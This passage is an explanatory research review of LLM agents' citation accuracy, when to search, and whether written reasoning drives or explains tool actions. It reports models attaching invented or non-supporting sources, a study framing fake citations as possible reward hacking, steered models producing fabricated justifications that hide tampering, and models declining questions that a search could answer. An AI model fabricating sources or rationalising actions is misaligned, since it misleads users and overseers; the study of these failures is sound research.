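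Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, which suggests that they came from a real but outdated search index. Rao and colleagues suggest that this agent may cite only pages it has visited, while other systems may write plausible addresses by blending parts of ones they have seen. They couldn't check this without access to the companies' software. Four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, had about 110 dead links in total, and none were stale because all were missing from the archive.

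Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive has gaps, and if it never saved a page that has since disappeared, the test wrongly counts the link as invented. They acknowledge this in a footnote. The test also treats most failed requests as dead pages. When they reopened a sample of problem links in a real browser, about half of those with connection errors led to sites that were still running. They left out 13 of the 23 systems for which they had data, including three whose links all appeared to be invented. The models are from 2024 and 2025.

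They then tested three models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare, where a missing source matters more. However, the links came from the search tools' output, not the written answers, so the rates partly reflect the quality of the search indexes.

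### Why would a model invent a reference?

One explanation for fake citations is that the model has not learned a suitable source and generates something similar. Another is that training rewarded answers with references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the second explanation on open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, comparing base models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants.

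Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the assistants but not in the base models as a group. The two effects differed by 48 points in the first analysis and by 42 after three more models were added. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had less effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features such as the number of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

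Training that rewards the appearance of evidence could explain this, but Naboulsi acknowledges that the assistants may just be following the instruction to provide citations. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

### Can a model repair its own links?

Dead links are one of the easier errors to fix because a program can find most of them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool called urlhealth that classifies a link as live, stale, probably hallucinated or unknown. They let three models use it to check their links while answering 435 questions and replace the ones that failed.

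The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out links whose status is unknown, mostly because websites block automated visitors. Unknown links made up 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed. In the browser check, 11% of a sample of unknown links were dead. If that rate also applies here, the true share of dead links is about 1 to 2 points higher, which is still a large improvement.

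The much smaller model GPT-5 nano called the tool but didn't act on the results. It kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live. This is much like ReAct's loops, where the model also repeats itself despite clear feedback.

Checking that a page exists doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. A model could pass this check by replacing an invented link with any live page on the same topic.

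### A working link is not enough

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the difference. They had 14 models write reports on research questions and tested each link in three ways: whether the page opened, whether it was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A language model judged the second and third. These are the results for five of the models:

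| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always worked, but fewer than half supported the claims they accompanied. A reader who only checked that a few links opened, or glanced at the page titles, would trust these reports far too much.

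An unsupported claim may still be true. Onweller and colleagues counted a link as a failure if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. Their program also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without a link. Models often cite this way, but the rule can match a source to sentences it was never meant to support. The low scores therefore measure how much of a report a reader can confirm from its links.

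When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. GPT-5.4's support rate was already down to 46% at 10 calls, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100 calls, and then halved to 17% at 150. That 17% looks unusually low compared with the 48% it scored in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls.

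Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may not have got the claim from that page. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wallat and colleagues in which, for up to 57% of citations, the model wrote from memory and then attached a matching document.

### Where reports lose their sources

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three leading open-source deep research systems to find out how claims come to differ from their sources. Each system divides the work among several language model agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citations adequately supported 58.7% of the claims from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% of those from MS-Agent and 7.1% of those from TrajectoryKit.

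For a sentence with inadequate support, the method compares what the last agent wrote with what it had received. If the agent handled its material correctly, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the material, and so on. It distinguishes four errors:

- The agent adds something that its material doesn't support, which is a hallucination.
- It relies on a note that had no source.
- It drops the source. AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders but left out the link to the letter.
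- It cites only some of the sources. One sentence gave the size of an investment by the firm PwC and its share of annual income, but the cited press release contained only the first figure.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source for it. This resembles the shift from invented facts to subtler errors in ReAct, although here the cause seems to be the strength of the model.

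The method attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, but the researcher did worse in a separate test of each agent's work, with errors in 71% of its sentences compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. The method traces errors backward from the end and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If the orchestrator drops the source from a note that was already false, the method records only the orchestrator's mistake.

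Agents were most reliable when they worked with one document at a time. AI-Q made errors in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages and 62% of its summaries of several search results. MS-Agent made errors in 0.9% of its summaries of single pages. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support declines as the number of searches grows.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added a sentence to its instructions telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70% without reducing the quality of the reports.

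The diagnosis comes from only 20 questions, and its automatic judge matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. The repairs were tested on 50 questions, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be partly luck. There is somewhat firmer evidence that using the original extracts made the citations more accurate. The share of citations relevant to their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

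## When should a model search instead of relying on memory?

A search takes time and costs money, and it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. To measure this, Shao and colleagues split test questions by whether chain of thought had answered them correctly without searching. On HotpotQA, it had answered half correctly. Self-ask with search got only 77.5% of that half right, while ITER-RETGEN, with two rounds of search, got 88.0%.

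The table shows judged accuracy on HotpotQA, with the questions split in two different ways:

| Questions | Self-ask | ITER-RETGEN |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought was right without search | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Chain of thought was wrong without search | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| The search found a passage containing the answer | 78.1 | 86.9 |
| The search found no such passage | 29.9 | 40.8 |

Searching still raised the score overall. Self-ask lost about 11 points on questions that the model could answer from memory and gained 26 on the others. But a perfect rule that searched only when memory would fail would have scored about 76 instead of 64.8.

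Some of that loss has other causes, since self-ask also changes the format of the reasoning and some of the original right answers were probably lucky. On MuSiQue, ITER-RETGEN kept slightly fewer right answers than self-ask (66.9% against 68.5%), so its advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. On Bamboogle, self-ask with search did worse than chain of thought without it, losing about 20 right answers and gaining 14.

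A search can mislead a model, as happened in one ITER-RETGEN run. The question was how many people the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, can seat. The first search found the arena's name, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, but also a page about a different arena in Maine with 5,948 seats, and the model gave that number for the Colisée. A second search found the right page and the right number, 3,677.

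Irrelevant passages can do much more damage than this. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* includes a test where the searchable collection was unrelated to the questions. A small Llama 3 model answered 65.2% correctly by itself and 34.3% when the program always added retrieved passages to its input. Real search engines seldom return results this irrelevant, and the harm is usually smaller. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, Jiang and colleagues found that one search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%. Shao and colleagues got a one-point gain from a single search on the same set, so it is unclear whether searching once helps or hurts there.

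### Switching when the samples disagree

Suppose the model's answer from memory is right with probability m, and its answer after a search would be right with probability r. Searching improves accuracy only if r is greater than m. Before the search, a program can estimate m from the agreement among several chains of thought, but it has little basis for estimating r.

The two combined methods of Yao and colleagues handle this differently:

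- **Memory first.** Sample n chains of thought. If the most common answer has fewer than n/2 votes, run ReAct. With 21 chains, ten votes or fewer trigger a search.
- **Search first.** Run ReAct. If it runs out of steps, vote among chains of thought instead.

When the program searches first, it falls back on memory only if ReAct returns nothing, so it accepts a wrong answer taken from the wrong page. Voting first has a different weakness, since the program accepts any wrong answer that most of the chains reach.

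Both combinations needed only three to five chains to match the score of self-consistency with 21. This saves less computation than it appears to, since a ReAct run also needs several calls to the model.

*Verify-and-Edit* also uses a threshold of about half, 3 out of 5, though its agreement score weights the chains by their probability instead of counting votes. When Zhao and colleagues varied the threshold on their HotpotQA subset, accuracy rose until the threshold was close to 3 and then fell. Above that point most of the answers were already right, and editing them mainly added noise.

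I wouldn't treat half as a general rule, though.

The best threshold is the level of agreement at which r equals m, so it should rise with a better search engine and fall with a worse one. The test set was small and deliberately hard. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

### FLARE checks each sentence

Voting gives one decision for a whole question. FLARE, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, decides again for every sentence, using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words:

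1. Have the model draft the next sentence without retrieved text.
2. Look up the probability of each token in the draft. If none is below a threshold θ, keep the sentence.
3. Otherwise, search. The query is either the draft with its low-probability words removed or a question about those words.
4. Have the model rewrite the sentence using the results, then go on to the next one.

In the example about Joe Biden's university, a low probability for the university's name would trigger a search before the false sentence entered the answer. Removing the doubtful words from the query helped a little, raising exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 48.8 with the whole draft as the query to 51.0 with the best removal setting.

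The model never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1. Jiang and colleagues tested values in between. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy stopped improving once about 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell when more than half of sentences triggered one. Searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well.

With tuned settings, FLARE scored 51.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 39.4 for a single search and 28.2 for no search. On StrategyQA it scored 77.3, beating both a single search and the 72.9 the model scored without search. This is fairly good evidence that choosing when to search can make search help where it would otherwise hurt, although some of the gain comes from FLARE's better queries.

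Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model wrote a search request whenever it needed one. It scored only 42.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With the GPT-3 model of early 2023, having a program use the model's probabilities to decide when to search worked better than letting the model decide.

A word can have a low probability because several others would have done equally well, rather than because knowledge is missing, and FLARE then runs a needless search. The method brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions. It also requires more computation, because the model has to write every doubtful sentence twice.

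### Sure of an outdated fact

Word probabilities and agreement between samples measure a model's confidence, not its accuracy. Confident answers are usually right, but they can be wrong when a fact has changed since training. The model may have read the old version thousands of times, so it will repeat that version in every sample and give it a high probability.

This explains why self-consistency triggered corrections on only 37% of the questions in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, compared with 95% for EditCoT, even though all the questions depended on altered facts.

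However, EditCoT looks up every step of the reasoning, so it isn't really a rule for deciding when to search. It catches confident errors because it runs the searches that a confidence rule tries to avoid. The 95% figure therefore supports searching by default when facts may have changed, but it is little help in working out how to search less.

FLARE did badly on the same kind of question, answering 3.3% correctly with a Llama 3 model and 3.7% with a Qwen model. A system that always searched once got about 10% with each, and EditCoT got 35.4% and 34.2%. According to the paper, the models were often confident about the outdated facts, so nothing triggered FLARE to search. The low score for the system that always searched suggests that a model may also receive the new fact and still not use it properly.

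Checking every step does much less harm than inserting passages every time, provided the model can ignore what it finds. On the questions with an unrelated collection, EditCoT lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 65.2% to 59.7%, while inserting passages every time lowered it by 31 points. EditCoT's check for conflicts with the retrieved text also helps on altered facts. Without it, accuracy on a sample of 300 questions fell from 40.3% to 32.3%.

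### Models that decide for themselves

Newer models usually receive a set of tools and decide themselves when to call them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested how well they do this on mathematics problems. They ran each model eight times per problem without tools, and counted a problem as easy for that model if at least half of the runs were right. Then they made tools available. These are results for four models on GSM8K:

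| Model | Easy problems, without → with tools | Calls per easy problem | Hard problems, without → with tools | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% → 20.1% | 1.26 |

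Gemini called tools almost as often on problems it could already solve as on those it couldn't, and Claude called them more often on problems it could already solve.

The changes in accuracy are less reliable. Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty using the same eight runs that produced the scores without tools. Some problems counted as easy because the model got lucky, so its score on them would have dropped in any second test, with or without tools. For the same reason, scores on the hard problems would have risen.

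Zeng and colleagues measured tool use more finely and found overuse and underuse in the same model. They ran each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate how often a model could solve it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it could solve more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on problems it could solve less than 20% of the time. Gemini 3 also often failed to call a tool on its hardest problems. The researchers think the models mistakenly treated these problems as solved. In a separate test where none of the available tools fitted the request, leading models still called one about 20% of the time.

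Training that rewards only the final answer may be part of the reason models make needless tool calls, since those calls don't lower the reward. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, two models made 61% and 67% fewer rounds of tool calls on mathematics without losing accuracy.

Mathematics is an imperfect guide to when a model should search, because a model can often work out a mathematical result it doesn't remember, which is impossible with a fact like someone's birthday. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests search directly, using some questions that models can answer from memory and others that they have to look up. Without searching, all the models scored at least 98.5% on the questions they could answer from memory, so searching for those was unnecessary. They scored between 19% and 39% on the others without searching, largely because they often declined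 to answer.

GPT-5 mini and Grok got 84% to 86% of the second kind right when they searched. Claude Haiku and a Mistral model searched for far fewer of the questions that needed it. One model often chose "not enough information" without calling the search tool, which could have supplied the information. A simple program could help such a model by running a search whenever it declines to answer, but making the model more aware of what it doesn't know wouldn't help. Perfect scores were impossible because some questions had no findable answer, such as those that asked about an article without naming it.

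### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

Sometimes a model should decline to answer. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) and some are ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state).

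Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of responses that properly declined or expressed doubt fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% and accounts for nearly two thirds of that drop. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The bigger problem is that most models answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

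Xie and colleagues also measured what each correct response cost:

cost per correct response = Σ(generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

The weights reflect typical prices, with one search costing about as much as 500 generated tokens. Search doubled this cost on average, from 382 to 765. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the cost was about 1,020 with ordinary search and 38,900 for the deep research version. Raising o4-mini's search limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the cost per correct response, while the share of correct responses fell from 60.9% to 60.1%.

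To count wasted searches, researchers took the questions that six models got right and had the models answer again after fewer searches. The models had used an average of 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough. By this measure, they searched about 70% more than necessary, but that amounts to only about one extra search for every four questions. The measure also counts a search as wasted if it confirms a correct memory, though a user who wants a source might find that search useful.

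The retrieved text seems to influence whether models decline to answer. Models declined only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant passages appeared to support some answer, but at least 89% of the time when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Few passages indicate that a question has no answer, because people mostly write down what they know. Adding ten artificial passages of this kind per question to the collection made models decline more often by less than four percentage points. The researchers suspect this was partly because the search ranked the added passages too low.

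Simply telling six models that they could decline worked better. It raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the instruction is worth adding when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. Few ordinary users are likely to ask that many, but a system that handles vague requests might well receive that many.

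### Answering first, then deciding

*Thinker* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory check to a trained search model. The model splits a question into sub-questions and tries to answer each from memory. It then judges whether its answer is correct, and a program finds the lowest token probability in that answer. The model skips the search only if it judges the answer correct and that probability is above a threshold. Using the minimum keeps easy words such as "the" from hiding one doubtful name, as they might in an average.

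The check reduced searches by 16.0% on TriviaQA and by 17.8% on Bamboogle. It didn't hurt accuracy. Average exact match over seven question sets was 45.2 with the check and 44.7 without it, a difference too small to show that skipping searches improves answers.

Xu and colleagues report that 96.9% of decisions to skip a search were correct on TriviaQA and 97.8% on Bamboogle. These figures are generous because every skipped search counted as correct whenever the final answer was right. When the final answer was wrong, two other language models judged the skipped sub-questions, and the share of correct decisions was 79.4% on TriviaQA and 93.8% on Bamboogle.

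The reduction is also modest, since more than four fifths of the searches remained. The model had 7 billion weights, and a larger one that remembers more could presumably skip more searches. But the check adds extra work, because the model has to write and judge an answer from memory for each sub-question it might look up, including all those it then searches for anyway.

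## Do the written thoughts improve the result?

Written thoughts might make a model more accurate, show why it took an action, or help a person find its mistakes. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because a thought can improve an answer without stating the model's real reason for giving it.

### What ReAct's own tests found

On questions, the thoughts made little difference. ReAct beat Act, the version without thoughts, by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Yao and colleagues found much larger gains on two tasks that require many actions in a row:

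- **ALFWorld** is the text-based household game mentioned earlier, in which the model types commands to find objects and then move, clean, heat, cool or examine them.
- **WebShop** is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy one that meets every requirement in an instruction, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

In both tasks, the model decides when to write a thought, and most actions don't have one. The table shows how often PaLM succeeded.

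| Prompt | ALFWorld, best of six prompts | ALFWorld, average of six | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only (Act) | 45% | – | 30.1% |
| Short status notes instead of thoughts | 53% | 48% | – |
| ReAct | 71% | 57% | 40.0% |

Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the game or failed to break the goal into parts. The status notes covered only the current state and what the model still had to do. With these notes, the model often misjudged when it had finished a part of the task and had trouble working out where an object was likely to be. ReAct's thoughts could also include common sense, for example that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.

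These gaps are too large to be chance, but the 26-point gap on ALFWorld probably overstates the value of thoughts. The paper lists scores for each of the six kinds of task, apparently using whichever prompt worked best for that kind. These scores average about 64% for Act and 75% for ReAct, so the gap is only 11 points when each method uses its best prompts.

ReAct's results also depended heavily on the choice of examples. Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games for each kind of task and made six prompts, each from a different ordered pair of them. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across the prompts, a difference almost as large as that between the best ReAct prompt and the best Act prompt.

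### The case against ReAct

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, argue that the examples, not the thoughts, explain ReAct's results. They kept the games and the rest of the procedure but changed the worked examples:

- **Position.** They gathered all the thoughts in an example into one plan before the first action.
- **Content.** They replaced each thought with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." In other versions they reversed the order of the sentences or added failed actions.
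- **Similarity.** They took one or both examples from a different kind of task, such as cooling an object when the model had to clean one.

PaLM was no longer available, so they used newer models. These are the ALFWorld success rates:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 34.3% | 44% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
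| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| ReAct, one example from another kind of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 60% |
| ReAct, both examples from another kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for their view. Every model failed almost completely when neither example matched the task, even though it could still write thoughts.

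Part of this collapse may have happened simply because the model had to guess how to word a command it had never seen. When it had to heat something, the prompt contained two examples of putting an object somewhere and no list of commands. But this can't explain another of their results. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the examples contained every command it needed.

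Bhambri and colleagues also replaced the names of objects in the examples with synonyms, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%. This is poor evidence that models can't handle synonyms, because the automatic replacement also damaged other words. In the printed prompt, "open refrigerator 1" became "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and a model that copies this command will fail.

### Were the thoughts useless?

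The results on thoughts are less clear than those on examples. ReAct did worse than Act with two of the models in the table and better with the other two. Only GPT-4's gap is clearly larger than chance. GPT-4 and Claude played just 60 games each, so their scores have a margin of error of about 12 points. (The paper gives narrower intervals, which appear to assume 100 games.)

Moving the thoughts to the start improved on ReAct for all the OpenAI models, which is good evidence that thoughts and actions don't need to alternate in ALFWorld. The plan at the start still consists of thoughts, so this isn't evidence against thoughts themselves. Three of the four models in the table did better with this plan than with no thoughts, and GPT-3.5 Instruct gained 18 points.

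The placebo results also differ by model. Claude's score fell by 27 points when its thoughts were made meaningless, so their content seems to have mattered. GPT-4 did slightly better with the placebo than with real thoughts, but far worse than with no thoughts, which suggests it had trouble with the format. GPT-4's ReAct score doubled to 53.3% when the examples showed how to go straight to the right object without searching the room.

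Several other models had trouble with the format. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the game didn't accept. Claude scored zero until the researchers told it to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. Comparing prompts under these conditions partly measures how well each model follows a fixed format.

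Bhambri and colleagues' WebShop scores are too close to zero to show whether thoughts help. No model succeeded more than 9% of the time with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40.0% in the original paper. They suggest that their random choice of instructions made the tasks less similar to the example.

### Does the critique apply to questions?

Neither version of the critique tested question answering. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) noted in the earlier version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, that ReAct was also tested on HotpotQA and FEVER, but they limited their study to planning.

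This matters most for the finding about position. A model can plan a whole ALFWorld task before it starts, because the steps are to find the object, take it and put it somewhere, and nothing in the house changes by itself. But in the Colorado orogeny question, the model can't name the High Plains until it has read the first page.

That doesn't mean the model has to write a thought between the two searches. Act, which writes no thoughts, also sees the first result before it chooses the second query, and it scored nearly as well as ReAct. So there was never strong evidence that ReAct's thoughts made it more accurate at answering questions.

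Question answering may depend less on similar examples. IRCoT still beat a single search when the examples in its prompt came from a different question set. But those examples were also multi-hop questions, so the change was smaller than replacing a cleaning task with a cooling task.

Newer models often receive instructions and tool descriptions instead of worked examples, so the finding about similarity doesn't apply directly to them. They may still do better on tasks that resemble their training. Separate tests are needed to find out whether written thoughts help these models.

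### Giving newer models a place to think

One way to test whether written thoughts help is to give the model a "think" tool, which stores whatever the model writes and does nothing else. The model can read this text in later steps, as it can with a ReAct thought.

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, made five models use such a tool before every step of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and of tasks on a phone. A second language model played the customer. The table shows the chance, in percent, that two attempts at the same task both succeed, without the tool and then with it:

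| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 → 45.5 | 30.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5 → 52.5 | 31.3 → 40.7 | 37.7 → 35.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 32.0 | 15.8 → 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.7 → 46.1 | 34.7 → 35.3 | 30.8 → 29.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.6 → 55.7 | 31.3 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 25.2 |

Forced thinking lowered 10 of the 15 scores. GPT-4.1's retail score fell from 63.48 to 52.46, while its airline score rose by about nine points. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since each result comes from three attempts per task.

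Li and colleagues think the problem is that the customer can't see the thoughts. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The model without the tool explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. With the tool, the model didn't mention this rule, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

To test whether missing information caused the failures, researchers took failed runs and added the information to the model's message before it first changed an order or booking. This corrected that first change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

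Prompting the models to give customers the relevant facts before asking for a decision worked better. It raised the average success rate of GPT-4o with forced thinking from 52.3% to 57.6%, close to its rate without the tool. DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered a little over 60% of its loss.

Thinking has more obvious value on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off. In their system, some copies of the model describe patterns in the grids, and others turn the descriptions into a program.

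Removing the think tool from the copies that write the program lowered the score from 57.50% to 51.75%, a loss of 5.75 points (95% interval 2.5 to 9). It also cut the cost per puzzle by 32%. The copies that look for patterns kept their own think tool, so this comparison measures only part of the value of thinking. In a simpler test where the model answered in a single call, requiring it to write its reasoning first raised its score from 15.5% to 30.0%.

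Moghe and Chin can't tell whether the think tool helps because of what the model writes or because writing more text gives it more computation. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these explanations using a small file-management task in which the model has to archive log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announces that a file's lock has changed but doesn't give its new state, so the model has to work out the state from the history.

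Without reasoning, 22.8% of the attempts by Qwen3-8B to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each action, this fell to about 2%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to under 5%. (Whether the model should also keep its earlier reasoning is a separate question.)

They then took saved points from these runs and changed only the text before the next command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. A row of dots as long as that reasoning left the rate at 47%, so extra text alone didn't help. Even a correct table of every file's state lowered it only to 32%. The model seems to need to work out what the facts mean for its next action, which is what Yao and colleagues expected thoughts to do.

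These results conflict with the good placebo scores in ALFWorld, but the tasks differ. In ALFWorld, a model can often copy the pattern of a similar example, whereas the file task requires it to combine several past events, and no example can supply the answer. Both Qwen models had also learned to reason before acting, unlike the older models that Bhambri and colleagues tested. However, the file task is small, and two models from one company are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

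Reasoning can also make tool use worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model did a calculation in its thoughts, got it wrong and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. In other cases, it worded a search query to fit its existing assumptions, or concluded that a document was inaccessible without trying to find it. The same model succeeded in the first two situations with reasoning switched off.

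### Does the action follow the thought?

A thought could improve accuracy and still be a false account of why the model acted. Mouseli and Moayedi tested the connection between thoughts and actions by swapping thoughts between two versions of the same history that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of 114 pairs. When it was given the reasoning written for the version in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as when the file really was unlocked (45 pairs). Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar result. The models acted on the reasoning they were given even though the history contradicted it.

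However, editing only the sentences about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The models apparently followed the conclusion or plan in the reasoning more than the individual facts. When the lock had changed since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

So the text of a thought can determine an action, but something else may have determined the thought. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs that a model has already decided whether to call a tool when it starts reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the decision from the numbers inside the network just before the first word of reasoning.

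On two models and two sets of tasks, the probe scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because the probe may partly be detecting which requests plainly call for one of the available tools.

To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with calling a tool, or in the opposite direction. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model responded that it couldn't play music. The altered model generated reasoning that the user must have wanted the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

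The reasoning usually supported the altered decision. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed, and in one test with Qwen3-4B they agreed on 58 cases where the model had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, they found that the reasoning contained invented facts or assumptions about what the user wanted. A reader could not tell from such reasoning that someone had tampered with the model.

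But the researchers applied the change throughout the reasoning, not only before it, so the altered reasoning may have helped produce the new decision. In the same test, the change reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it switched off. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, switching it off should have had little effect.

Other work suggests that the timing of a model's decision depends on its training and on the type of decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or hold back. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could read the decision with a score of 0.976, but for most of the reasoning it did little better than a classifier that used only the text. In a version of the model that decided directly, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the start.

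*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that, in one family of models, a probe could largely predict before the reasoning whether a model would fail to make a necessary tool call. For needless calls, the probe's average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.083 before the reasoning to 0.676 at its end in Qwen3-4B. The model seems to reason its way into many needless calls, whereas it has often settled on skipping a necessary one before it starts reasoning.

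These findings are compatible with the results of swapping thoughts, because a model's initial tendency can shape its reasoning, which can then determine what it does. A thought is therefore better evidence of what the model will do next than of why it does it.

### Can people use the thoughts to find mistakes?

Yao and colleagues got a model to succeed at a household game it had failed by editing its written thoughts, but they didn't test whether people find more mistakes in transcripts with thoughts than in those with only actions and results.

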